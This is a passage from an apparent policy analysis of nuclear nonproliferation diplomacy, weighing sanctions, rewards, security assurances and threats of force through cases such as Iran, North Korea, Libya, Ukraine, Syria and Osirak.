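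He extended the work in a 2018 book, which four scholars reviewed in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*. By the book's count, sanctions stopped an ongoing programme in three of 22 cases. The failures included South Africa from 1975 to 1982 and North Korea from 2002.

### Objections to the study

Matthew Fuhrmann argued in the roundtable that Miller's comparison of the periods before and after the 1976 sanctions laws may credit the laws with some of the effect of the non-proliferation treaty, which took effect only six years earlier, in 1970. Miller replied that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty was not enough without sanctions. He also found a separate statistical effect of dependence when he controlled for treaty membership. He conceded that the effects of the treaty and the sanctions laws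 are hard to separate fully.

Two other reviewers, Julia Macdonald and Jayita Sarkar, pointed to limits on the supply of technology as an explanation. After India's test in 1974, the exporting countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control sales. Miller doubted that this explained the pattern, because supply controls should have held back America's adversaries as well as its friends. But he also noted that European governments had sold enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries before 1980, and he knew of no clear case after that. He took this as a success for American policy. It also means that technology became harder to buy at about the same time as starting a programme became riskier.

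Macdonald complained instead that Miller mostly inferred what governments believed from what they did. Taiwan, for example, may have taken American threats seriously but feared Washington would abandon it anyway, or thought it could hide the work. Miller agreed he needed more evidence from inside these governments.

Sarkar also argued that the United States was too weak economically in the 1970s to hurt its allies much, and that the laws mainly calmed critics in Congress. South Korea and Taiwan are evidence against this view, since both gave in to American pressure.

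Miller's measure of dependence has another problem, because a country with American troops on its soil has more to lose from a quarrel with the United States but also less need of a bomb. Protection alone can't explain why more of these countries held back after 1976 unless it also became more reliable. It did not in Taiwan's case, since the United States ended its defence treaty with the island in 1980. Miller's main finding therefore looks sound, though he probably gives the laws too much credit. Syria, whose secret reactor Israel bombed after Miller's data ended, fits the pattern because it had little to lose from American sanctions.

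The finding is little help in dealing with governments that have already started. The best evidence about them comes from the two cases where sanctions were most severe.

### Iran, 2010–13

The Security Council passed its fourth round of sanctions on Iran in June 2010, but American and European measures did most of the economic damage. Under a US law passed that July, foreign banks could lose their American accounts if they dealt with blacklisted Iranian banks. At the end of 2011 Congress extended the penalty to banks that handled oil payments through Iran's central bank. It exempted countries that kept cutting their purchases of Iranian oil, which gave China, India, Japan and others a reason to buy less without having to stop.

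In March 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected the Iranian banks on the EU's blacklist. In July the EU stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. At $100 a barrel, the lost sales would have brought in about $51 billion a year. From early 2013 Iran also had trouble bringing home its remaining oil revenue, because American rules kept the money in the buyer's country. Iran's currency, the rial, fell from about 12,000 to the dollar in mid-2011 to about 35,000 in October 2012.

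Over the same three years that sanctions badly hurt its economy, Iran increased its installed centrifuges from about 8,500 to about 19,000.

Iran signed the interim deal in November 2013, after Washington signalled that it might accept limited enrichment and Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani as president. Sanctions probably helped him win, though voters had other complaints about the previous government. Pressure also seems to have persuaded Iran to bargain over the size of its programme, since it agreed in 2015 to run about 5,000 centrifuges, far fewer than it had installed.

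In March 2005, before the UN had imposed any sanctions, Iran offered the Europeans a deal under which it would have started with about 3,000 centrifuges. The Europeans, with American backing, insisted that it have none. So Iran was willing to accept a limit before it faced severe sanctions, and the sanctions that followed never got it to give up centrifuges entirely.

Events since 2018 also suggest that the American concession on enrichment was probably necessary for the 2013 deal. Trump left the nuclear deal in 2018 and demanded an end to enrichment. Renewed American sanctions at times pushed Iran's oil exports below their 2013 level, but Iran expanded its programme. The comparison with 2013 is imperfect, because the Europeans opposed the new sanctions and Iran had just seen Washington abandon an agreement. The earlier sanctions made Iran more eager for relief and improved the terms, but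 a deal without them is easier to imagine than a deal without the concession. Miller himself told the roundtable that inducements had mattered in Iran.

### North Korea, 2006–17

The Security Council tightened its sanctions on North Korea after almost every major test. These were the main steps:

| Resolution | Date | After | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 | October 2006 | First nuclear test | Bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods |
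| 1874 | June 2009 | Second nuclear test | Ban on nearly all arms exports; a panel of experts to monitor sanctions |
| 2094 | March 2013 | Third nuclear test | Limits on banking and on moving cash |
| 2270 | March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test | Inspection of all cargo; restrictions on coal and iron exports |
| 2321 | November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | Annual cap on coal exports |
| 2371 | August 2017 | Long-range missile tests | Full bans on coal, iron, lead and seafood exports |
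| 2375 | September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports; limits on fuel imports |
| 2397 | December 2017 | Another long-range missile test | Refined oil imports capped at 500,000 barrels a year; workers abroad to go home |

Until 2016, UN sanctions on North Korea mostly did not restrict ordinary trade. The country's trade with China roughly quadrupled between 2006 and 2014, to nearly $7 billion a year. North Korea had tested four nuclear weapons by March 2016, when the Security Council first restricted its coal exports. By the time the Council banned its textile exports 18 months later, North Korea had tested six and was close to having a missile that could reach the United States.

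The later sanctions did hurt North Korea's economy. By South Korean estimates, its exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018. At the Hanoi summit in February 2019, North Korea asked for relief from the economic parts of five UN resolutions passed in 2016 and 2017, and offered to dismantle its Yongbyon nuclear complex in return. Trump refused because the offer left out the North's weapons and its other sites. The proposal is good evidence of which sanctions mattered to Kim Jong Un and what he would give up to have them lifted.

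China's share of North Korea's trade, excluding trade with South Korea, rose from a little over half in 2006 to about 95 percent in 2017. As other countries stopped trading with the North, enforcement came to depend on China, which feared the North Korean government's collapse. China enforced the bans fairly strictly in late 2017 and less strictly once Kim began meeting foreign leaders. Iran, by contrast, had sold its oil to many countries, and none of them needed the Iranian government to survive as much as China needed North Korea's to. Secondary sanctions were also less useful against the North. The United States cut off the Bank of Dandong, a small Chinese bank, in 2017, as it had Banco Delta Asia, but it left China's biggest banks alone because cutting them off would have damaged the American economy.

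In January 2020 North Korea closed its border to keep out Covid-19. Its trade with China fell by about 80 percent that year, to just over $500 million, but it made no concessions on its weapons. Sanctions that reduce trade by a similar amount are therefore unlikely to make it disarm.

### After the monitors left

Sanctions evasion grows over time. Smugglers find reliable routes, scarcity raises their profits, and officials in the enforcing countries move on to other problems. Monitors slow this by naming the ships, companies and banks involved. The UN's panel of experts began doing so for North Korea in 2009, though its Chinese and Russian members could soften its reports.

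On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen Security Council members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia had by then begun buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, in breach of sanctions it had voted for, and the panel was investigating the purchases. The panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions stayed in force because ending them would have required a resolution that the United States could veto.

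In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the panel. In its first report, in May 2025, the team found that North Korea had sent Russia up to nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition in 2024, along with more than 11,000 soldiers. It also found that Russia had supplied North Korea with air defence equipment and over a million barrels of refined oil, at least twice the annual UN limit.

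In its second report, on cybercrime, in October 2025, the team estimated that North Korean hackers stole $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The total for those 21 months is about what the country earned from all its exports in 2016. North Korea loses some of the money paying to launder it, but the coal and textile bans clearly matter less to a government with such an income.

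The monitoring team can publish more freely than the panel could, since no member is protecting North Korea. But it has no UN mandate and all its members are American allies or close partners, so Russia and China can dismiss its findings as partisan. Some findings are still hard to dispute, such as the troop deployment, which Russia and North Korea both confirmed in April 2025. Russia chose to carry on, and better monitoring can do little about a permanent member of the Security Council that breaks the sanctions openly.

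### When more pressure stops helping

Richard Nephew, who handled sanctions for the American team that negotiated with Iran, describes sanctions in a later book as a contest between pain and resolve. The sanctioning government inflicts pain to wear down the target's resolve, and it has to keep checking both because pain may level off as the target adapts and resolve may harden. Nephew wants governments to decide at the start what they would settle for, tell the target what that is, and be willing to admit failure.

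The target also has to believe that conceding will end the sanctions. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), an essay for the Washington research institute CNAS, Miller quotes Nephew's warning about targets who see "almost nothing that they can do" to satisfy the other side. Miller argues that the United States has taught targets to expect this through its dealings with Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran.

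The isolated government in the earlier example values a weapon at 30 and faces wide sanctions that cost it 45, so it would stop if it expected them all to be lifted in return. If it expects sanctions worth 20 to stay in place whatever it does, stopping saves it only 25, and it carries on. Washington could add new sanctions worth 10 and promise to lift those, or credibly promise to lift 10 of the 20 that the target thinks are permanent. Either would raise the saving to 35, and the target would stop. When a target doubts that relief will come, making relief more certain can be as effective as adding pressure, and it doesn't require China's help.

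The United States has difficulty making such promises while Democrats and Republicans disagree. Bell et al. (2023) argue that domestic consensus made American commitments credible over the long term. Miller suggests consulting Congress earlier, using export credits to deliver relief quickly, and putting the nuclear issue ahead of other disputes.

A negotiator can test whether pressure is still working by comparing the target state's offers before and after the last increase. Only changes in what the state offers to do about the programme itself count, since it can easily propose a new timetable or adopt a friendlier tone. If the state's economy has got worse but its offer hasn't changed, another increase of the same kind will probably fail too. The negotiator then has reason to change its own offer, especially if the programme is growing in the meantime, as Iran's was in early 2013.

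How long sanctions have lasted is a rougher guide. Lopez finds that sanctions are most likely to change behaviour within two and a half years. That may be because the governments easiest to move gave way early, so it does not prove that sanctions lose their force at that point. The length of time also depends on which measure one counts from. Iran's interim deal came less than two years after the law on oil payments, but almost seven years after the first UN sanctions.

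The American blockade of Iranian ports in 2026 is an act of force, but the same test applies because Washington is counting on economic pain. Iran shortened its timetables that autumn but kept the same conditions, which suggests that the blockade was not changing its position. The Iranian president's offer to dilute the uranium may be an exception, and Washington could find out whether it is by stating exactly which restrictions it would lift in return.

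## Offering rewards and security assurances

Besides lifting sanctions, which restores something a state used to have, governments can offer it something new, such as a power station or a promise not to attack. *Think positive* (Cone, 2017) divides such inducements into economic ones, like money and technology, and security ones, like alliances, diplomatic recognition and promises of restraint. The table below matches the main offers to the four motives for a weapons programme.

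| Offer | Motive it can address | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel or power stations | Domestic interests | Nobody can take back burnt fuel, and reactors take years to build |
| Money or debt relief | Bargaining leverage | The government can spend it on the programme |
| Trade and investment | Domestic interests, especially exporters | Private firms may not come |
| Diplomatic recognition | Prestige | Opponents at home call it a reward for cheating |
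| Technical help with civilian nuclear power | Prestige, work for the scientists | The skills may also help build a bomb |
| Security assurances | Fear of attack | The state must trust the government it fears |

In *Nuclear Bargaining*, Reardon (2010) argues that rewards work by strengthening groups inside the state that already favour a deal. He advises negotiators to keep a reward reversible if the state could easily restart its programme. By that test, monthly oil shipments are safer than one large payment.

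### What the statistics show

In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics compared rewards and punishments using data on countries with nuclear weapons programmes from 1945 to 2012. For each country and year, Petrovics recorded which of ten policies other governments were using on it, and whether the country expanded or cut back its enrichment and reprocessing plants the following year. This method picks up temporary steps, such as Iran's suspension of enrichment in 2003, that a study of final outcomes would miss.

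| Policy | Cutbacks without it | Cutbacks with it | Expansions without it | Expansions with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cooperation agreement | 5.1% | 12.2% | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| Limited defence agreement | 6.3% | 13.7% | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| Foreign aid | 9.2% | 5.9% | 15.7% | 12.7% |
| Nuclear sanctions | 9.1% | 6.3% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Military threats | 8.1% | 7.7% | 14.4% | 23.1% |
| Military force | 6.5% | 8.6% | 10.5% | 16.2% |

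Cutbacks were more than twice as common after nuclear cooperation agreements, in which another country helps with civilian nuclear power. They were rarer after foreign aid, perhaps because a payment doesn't show how the donor will behave later. The figures for threats come from only 26 country-years.

Countries often face several of these policies at once. When Petrovics accounted for this overlap and for changes over time, a cooperation agreement raised the odds of a cutback by about 80 percent. Force nearly tripled the odds of a cutback but also nearly doubled the odds of an expansion. The apparent benefit of defence agreements became too uncertain to rely on. Nuclear sanctions had no clear effect in either direction, although Petrovics describes them as counterproductive.

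The result for cooperation agreements is also less certain than it appears, because it loses statistical significance when Petrovics compares each country only with itself in other years. Petrovics thinks the sample is too small for that test, but the countries that got these agreements may also have differed from the others beforehand.

Counting plants also produces some odd results. Ukraine has no cutbacks in the data, even though it sent its Soviet warheads to Russia. All the other countries had only 45 of the 77 cutbacks behind the table, so at least 32 came from the five recognised nuclear powers. A negotiator can learn little about how to persuade North Korea from Britain closing a plant it no longer needs.

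*Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, a set of slides by Petrovics on an earlier version of the study, leaves out the five powers. Receiving help through a cooperation agreement multiplied the odds of a cutback by 6.4 and of an expansion by 5.4. The odds of a cutback rose most when the help came from a rival. Petrovics takes this as evidence that rewards work mainly by making the other government seem less threatening.

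Rupal Mehta's doctoral dissertation, *Deproliferation Dynamics*, covers 1945 to 2007 and finds that nearly three times as many states abandoned nuclear weapons work as continued it. Political and military rewards made stopping more likely, while sanctions and force may have made it less likely. Her later book, *Delaying Doomsday* (2020), puts more weight on punishment and argues for combining rewards with the threat of sanctions, backed by the possibility of military force. A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly objected that her data treat all sanctions alike, whether they affect a few people or an entire industry. He also wanted her to test whether threats had made states want nuclear weapons in the first place.

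In all these numbers, selection effects may make rewards look more effective than they are, since under Mehta's theory other governments threaten mainly the states that most want a weapon. There are also few weapons programmes to study, as Mehta acknowledges. The statistics are good evidence against the view that rewards usually backfire, but they aren't enough to predict what a particular offer will achieve.

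### Oil and reactors for North Korea

In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. The United States considered air strikes and sanctions. In June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and got Kim Il Sung to agree to freeze the nuclear program, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework.

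North Korea agreed to stop operating its one working reactor and its reprocessing plant, and to stop building two much larger reactors. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, by 2003. Until the first was finished, North Korea would get 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. The *Agreed Framework* describes the oil as making up for the energy lost through the freeze. But the working reactor had a capacity of only 5 megawatts, so most of the oil replaced electricity that North Korea had never produced.

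The United States also promised formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), this pledge was tied to North Korea's compliance with IAEA safeguards. So the promise that best addressed North Korea's fear of attack depended on inspections that North Korea kept delaying.

IAEA inspectors began monitoring the freeze at five facilities about a month after the signing, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The working reactor could have produced plutonium for about one bomb a year. By American estimates, the two larger reactors would eventually have produced about 275 kg a year, enough for more than 40 bombs at 6 kg each. North Korea never finished them, even after the deal collapsed. This was probably the most valuable result of the freeze, although North Korea might have struggled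 to finish them anyway because its economy was failing.

It was also cheap. By July 1999 North Korea had received 1.9 million tons of oil, which cost about $222 million. The reactors were estimated to cost $4 billion, and the GAO expected South Korea and Japan to pay for most of that.

### Late deliveries and the collapse of the deal

The United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to supply the oil and build the reactors. It was short of money from the start. Republicans had won control of Congress within weeks of the signing, and many of them disliked the deal. A U.S. Senate subcommittee later held a hearing on why KEDO was $47 million in debt and behind on its oil deliveries. According to *Arms Control Today*, North Korea's poor facilities for unloading and storing the oil caused some of the delay. In October 1999, Jones briefed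 Congress on reports that North Korea was diverting some of the oil and reselling it abroad (*Nuclear Nonproliferation*, 1999).

The reactors fell much further behind, and by late 2002 observers generally expected them to be finished well after 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Both sides again contributed to the delay. KEDO could not ship the main nuclear components until North Korea fully complied with its safeguards agreement. Verifying compliance would take the IAEA three to five years, and North Korea refused to let it start, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Another KEDO delay*.

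In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, told North Korean officials in Pyongyang that Washington knew about their enrichment programme. The Americans believed that the North Koreans had admitted to it, but North Korea later denied this. The freeze covered only plants in the plutonium programme. But according to NTI, a Washington research group, North Korea had also promised to take steps to carry out its 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which both Koreas had renounced enrichment. A secret enrichment programme therefore broke the deal.

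It is less clear why North Korea cheated. Some American officials thought it had never meant to keep its word. Others saw the enrichment work as insurance in case the United States broke its promises, which were already behind schedule. American intelligence dated the work to the second half of the 1990s, which fits both explanations.

KEDO decided in November 2002 to stop the oil shipments, and VOA News reported that the last one arrived that month. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and began extracting plutonium from the 8,000 rods. The enrichment programme was years from producing a bomb, while the plutonium was ready to use. Washington's refusal to reward a government that was cheating was reasonable, but cutting off the oil ended the freeze on the plutonium programme, which was the more urgent threat. In October 2003 President Bush offered a written security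 assurance from several countries. By then North Korea claimed to have finished reprocessing the rods, so the same promise would have achieved less than it could have a year earlier.

### Libya trades its weapons programmes

Libya's disarmament grew out of a dispute about terrorism. In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. The UN imposed sanctions in 1992 after Libya refused to hand over two suspects. Over the next 14 years, the two sides exchanged concessions in this order:

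| Date | What Libya did | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| April–July 1999 | Handed over the suspects for trial | Suspension of UN sanctions; diplomatic relations with Britain |
| August–September 2003 | Accepted responsibility for its officials' actions and agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion | A permanent end to UN sanctions |
| December 2003–February 2004 | Renounced its weapons programmes, admitted inspectors and let American aircraft take nuclear equipment away | An end to the US travel ban |
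| April–September 2004 | Continued dismantling | An end to most US trade sanctions; release of frozen assets |
| May–June 2006 | Had largely finished the nuclear and missile work | Full US relations; removal from the terrorism list |

Libya also tied its compensation payments to sanctions relief. Each victim's family would get up to $10 million: $4 million when the UN lifted its sanctions, $4 million when the United States lifted its own, and $2 million when Libya came off the terrorism list. This gave the families, who had lobbied for pressure on Libya, a financial interest in ending that pressure.

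In secret talks with American officials in 1999, Libya offered to give up its chemical weapons, but Washington wanted to settle the Lockerbie bombing case first. In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, Libyan envoys told British intelligence that Muammar Gaddafi was ready to discuss all his weapons programmes. British and American officers negotiated with them in secret for nine months. In October the two governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December Libya announced that it would disarm.

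Vice President Dick Cheney credited the Iraq war with Libya's decision to disarm, pointing out that Libya announced it five days after American forces captured Saddam Hussein. In *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), the political scientists Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock gave more credit to reciprocity, meaning that each side matched the other's concessions. They also thought it mattered that Washington asked Gaddafi to change his policies rather than give up power, that its threats were believable, and that influential Libyans wanted foreign investment. Most of these conditions were missing when earlier American pressure, including the 1986 bombing of Tripoli, failed. The reciprocity they describe resembles GRIT, a method Bekaj recommends, in which one side makes a small concession and invites the other to respond with one of its own.

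Cortright and Lopez say that Libya's decision "had little relation to the war in Iraq". They quote Flynt Leverett, who had handled the region at the White House, and Gaddafi's son Seif al-Islam, who both traced the deal to earlier diplomacy. But Seif al-Islam had an obvious reason to deny that his father was frightened, and Italy's prime minister reportedly said that Gaddafi had told him he was afraid.

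The 2003 invasion of Iraq cannot explain Libya's offer in 1999. But Libya went on buying centrifuge parts after that offer, so the earlier diplomacy had not ended the nuclear programme, and it was probably no coincidence that Gaddafi's envoys approached the British in the week of the invasion. The years of matched concessions probably made a deal possible, and fear of an attack probably hurried it. Libya also had little to lose by giving up the programme, since it had not got most of its centrifuges working. Cortright and Lopez call the seizure of the ship the immediate cause. But the seizure came seven months after Libya's approach, so it can only have made Libya disclose more, or sooner.

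### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited about 1,800 nuclear warheads, which it could not launch without codes held in Moscow. It wanted payment for the uranium in them and, above all, for Russia to respect its borders. Ukraine and Russia reached a deal on their own in September 1993, but it collapsed within days. The United States then joined the talks and offered money and a security assurance of its own.

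In January 1994 the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed the Trilateral Statement. Ukraine would send all the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia, which would dilute their uranium and return it as fuel for Ukraine's power stations. Within the first ten months, Ukraine would ship at least 200 warheads and Russia would supply fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to get this started and gave Ukraine aid for dismantling missiles. Russia also wrote off some of Ukraine's energy debts. Both sides could count warheads and fuel, and neither had to deliver everything at once. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

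Ukraine received its security assurances in the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, signed by the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States and the British prime minister. Russia, the United States and Britain made six promises:

- to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders
- not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows
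- not to use economic pressure to gain advantages over it
- to seek immediate help from the Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used"
- not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear power
- to consult if questions arose about these promises

The Budapest Memorandum did not commit any country to defend Ukraine. Its English text calls the security promises "assurances" because American officials reserved "guarantees" for allies, but the Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that means "guarantees". Cortright and Lopez also call them guarantees and report that Ukraine's leaders found them persuasive.

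After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine asked for the promised consultations. The American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was also in the city but did not attend. President Putin argued that a revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, to which Russia owed nothing. Lavrov later claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons, although it had also promised to respect Ukraine's borders. The United States and Britain kept their narrower promises and later sent far more weapons and money than the memorandum required. But they did not stop Russia, and Russia would have used its veto to block an appeal to the Security Council.

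### Do rewards invite blackmail?

Davenport notes that American officials often reject rewards as weakness. They worry that if one state gets oil for freezing a reactor, others will start building reactors.

Reardon thinks that rewarding one state is unlikely to lead others to start weapons programmes in the hope of being rewarded too. A government would have to expect a similar reward and value it above the cost of a nuclear programme and the risk of sanctions or attack. Few of the countries able to start a weapons programme have done so, even when they faced serious military threats. Petrovics adds that the most effective rewards, which are recognition and help with civilian nuclear power, are open to any country that complies with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a state doesn't need a weapons programme to get them.

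The record after 1994 mostly supports the view that rewards don't encourage other states to start weapons programmes. North Korea and Ukraine both received well-publicised rewards that year, but no wave of new programmes followed. Syria began building a reactor a few years later, but it hid the project and denied that it existed, whereas a state using a programme for blackmail has to let others know about it. The lack of imitators is weak evidence, since fear of American sanctions may also have deterred them. Blackmail has also happened before, when Italy and Japan used their nuclear potential to get concessions from Washington in the 1960s.

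A better-supported worry is that the same state will later demand further rewards. In 1998 North Korea asked for $300 million to let Americans inspect a suspected underground site, and in 2000 it wanted $1 billion a year to stop exporting missiles. Washington refused to pay cash in either case, though it gave food aid around the time of the inspection. Reardon found no sign that North Korea had broken an agreement to get a better one, but he warned that three cases were too few to settle the question. A negotiator should therefore expect the state to demand new rewards for anything the deal leaves out.

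### What other governments learned from Libya and Ukraine

In March 2011, after the Security Council authorized force to protect Libyan civilians, American, French and British aircraft began attacking Gaddafi's forces. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October. Britain had promised in 2006 to seek Security Council action if another state attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons. Neither Britain nor the United States had publicly promised not to intervene if Libyans rebelled against Gaddafi.

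Within days of the first strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the Americans had used promises of security and better relations to disarm the country and then attack it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for handing over his nuclear equipment. After its fourth nuclear test in 2016, North Korea again cited Libya, along with Iraq, as a state that had been destroyed after giving up its nuclear programme.

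These statements are on record, but it is harder to show that Libya's fate changed either government's policy. North Korea had tested two nuclear weapons before 2011 and had already said that it would not trade them for aid and recognition. Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2013 and 2015 despite Khamenei's remarks. The clearest effect came in May 2018, after Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea. North Korea threatened to pull out of the planned summit, and Trump briefly cancelled it before meeting Kim Jong Un in June.

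Most claims about how Ukraine's example influenced other countries are inferences. Dan Coats, then the American director of national intelligence, said in 2017 that states had learned from Libya and Ukraine never to give up nuclear weapons, but this was his view of what others had learned. A Chicago Council survey found 71 percent of South Koreans in favour of nuclear weapons in December 2021, before the 2022 invasion to which commentators linked that support. When South Korea's president raised the possibility of a South Korean bomb in 2023, he cited the threat from North Korea.

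Governments that doubt American promises can also point to the US exit from the Iran nuclear deal. *From Crisis to Opportunity* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) criticises the exit.

Days before the 2022 invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that if the memorandum's signatories would not consult and offer guarantees, Ukraine could treat the whole 1994 settlement as in doubt. In 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry called the memorandum a monument to short-sightedness. Ukraine has also sought more specific promises. In a ten-year agreement signed in January 2024, Britain promised to consult within 24 hours of any new Russian attack and to provide "swift and sustained" help, including weapons. The agreement does not create an alliance, but the deadline lets Ukraine check within a day whether Britain has begun to do what it promised.

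## Negotiating under the threat or use of force

A threat of attack works only if it comes with a security assurance that compliance will prevent the attack. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that a man who hears "stop or I'll shoot" will obey only if he expects stopping to save him. A government under threat therefore considers what it must give up, the risk of attack if it refuses, and the risk of attack if it complies.

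Suppose a government values its weapons programme at 30 units, and an attack would do it 60 units of harm. It thinks an attack is 70 percent likely if it refuses to give up the programme and 10 percent likely if it complies. It expects to lose 42 units if it refuses and 36 if it complies (30 for the programme and 6 for the remaining risk of attack), so it complies. If it comes to believe that the risk after complying is 30 percent, it expects to lose 48 units by complying, so it refuses. It also refuses if the risk after complying stays at 10 percent but the other side adds a demand for missiles that the government values at 20 units, because it would then expect to lose 56 units by complying.

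Governments that make threats tend to answer a refusal with a bigger threat. This helps only if it makes refusing more dangerous by a larger margin than it makes complying more dangerous. An army large enough to invade may increase both dangers, since it could also overthrow a government that has just handed over its best weapon. Proposals to deter AI projects by sabotage face a similar difficulty. A limited demand is easier to meet, and it also suggests that the threatening state could tolerate the other government afterwards.

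### Syria gives up its declared chemicals

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus known as Ghouta. The American government counted 1,429 dead, though some estimates were much lower. President Obama had said a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line", and he now prepared air strikes.

The threat was only partly believable. Britain's parliament voted against joining the strikes, and Obama then asked Congress for approval that he seemed unlikely to get. On 9 September a reporter asked John Kerry, the secretary of state, whether Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but wasn't about to. Within hours Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, urged Syria to put the weapons under international control, and his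 Syrian counterpart welcomed the idea. Obama and Putin had discussed something similar a few days before, so the proposal was less accidental than it looked.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans these weapons, and its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 September 2013 | Syria submits its accession to the convention; in Geneva, Kerry and Lavrov agree that it must declare its stock within a week and lose it by mid-2014 |
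| 27 September | The OPCW sets a detailed timetable, and the Security Council makes it binding in Resolution 2118 |
| End of October | Syria finishes disabling its declared production equipment |
| January–June 2014 | Ships carry the declared chemicals out of the port of Latakia |
| August 2014 | An American ship finishes neutralising about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals at sea |

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. It shipped all of them out, though months late.

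The United States wanted Assad out of power, but it demanded only that he give up his chemical weapons. He could do so and keep fighting the rebels with his other weapons. The deal also made him safer, since the United States could hardly bomb a government that was loading nerve agents onto ships under international supervision.

### What the patron did

Russia armed Assad and had already vetoed three Security Council resolutions on Syria, so it could press him in a way that Washington could not. Its involvement also let him accept a proposal from an ally rather than an ultimatum from the United States. Russia later supplied trucks to move the chemicals. China had similar influence over North Korea during the Six-Party Talks but used it less. Part of the difference is that Russia expected an attack on its client within weeks, and a deal was the easiest way to prevent it.

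Russia also weakened the penalty for cheating. Under Resolution 2118 the Council would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply, but this required another vote, which Russia could veto. In late 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the joint UN and OPCW investigation that had just found Syria responsible for a sarin attack. A patron that can get a government to sign an agreement may also protect that government from penalties for breaking it.

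### What Syria kept

Chlorine attacks began in the spring of 2014, while the last declared chemicals were still in the country. Chlorine has many ordinary uses, so Syria could keep it, but the convention bans using it as a weapon. Sarin was also used again, in an April 2017 attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that killed more than 80 people. The United States responded by firing 59 cruise missiles at the air base from which it said the attack was launched. A year later the United States, Britain and France struck chemical sites after a chlorine attack on Douma.

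The OPCW had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014 but could not search freely until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Syria had declared 26 locations in 2013, and the OPCW now suspects about 100 more. Army Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) reports that some of the bombs were of the type Assad's forces dropped in 2017.

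In June Syria's new government added a production plant, two storage sites and the hidden munitions to the old declaration. OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). In early November they identified more equipment that was probably for making or using chemical weapons.

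Nobody yet knows how much of Syria's chemical arsenal remains. Assad's officials hid or destroyed records, and landmines block some sites. Israel also bombed chemical stockpiles after Assad fell, as Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* notes. The bombing may have kept weapons from armed groups but may also have destroyed evidence.

The 2013 deal still did more than the planned air strikes probably would have. Bombing a store of nerve agent risks spreading it, and by mid-2014 the Islamic State group controlled much of eastern Syria and might have captured some of the stock if it had still been in the country. But the threat of attack applied mainly to steps that outsiders could see, such as loading a ship. Little pressure remained by the time inspectors began to doubt Syria's declaration, and Syria kept enough to go on killing people.

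### The raid on Osirak

Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981 without first making Iraq an offer, so the raid was not coercive bargaining. But it is one of the few cases that show how bombing affects a nuclear programme. Fuhrmann observes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that such attacks are relatively rare.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer draws on several new Iraqi sources to argue that the raid had mixed effects. Iraq had no covert weapons programme before the attack and started one because of it. But losing the reactor pushed Iraq away from plutonium and towards enriching uranium, which was harder and took longer. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a weapon.

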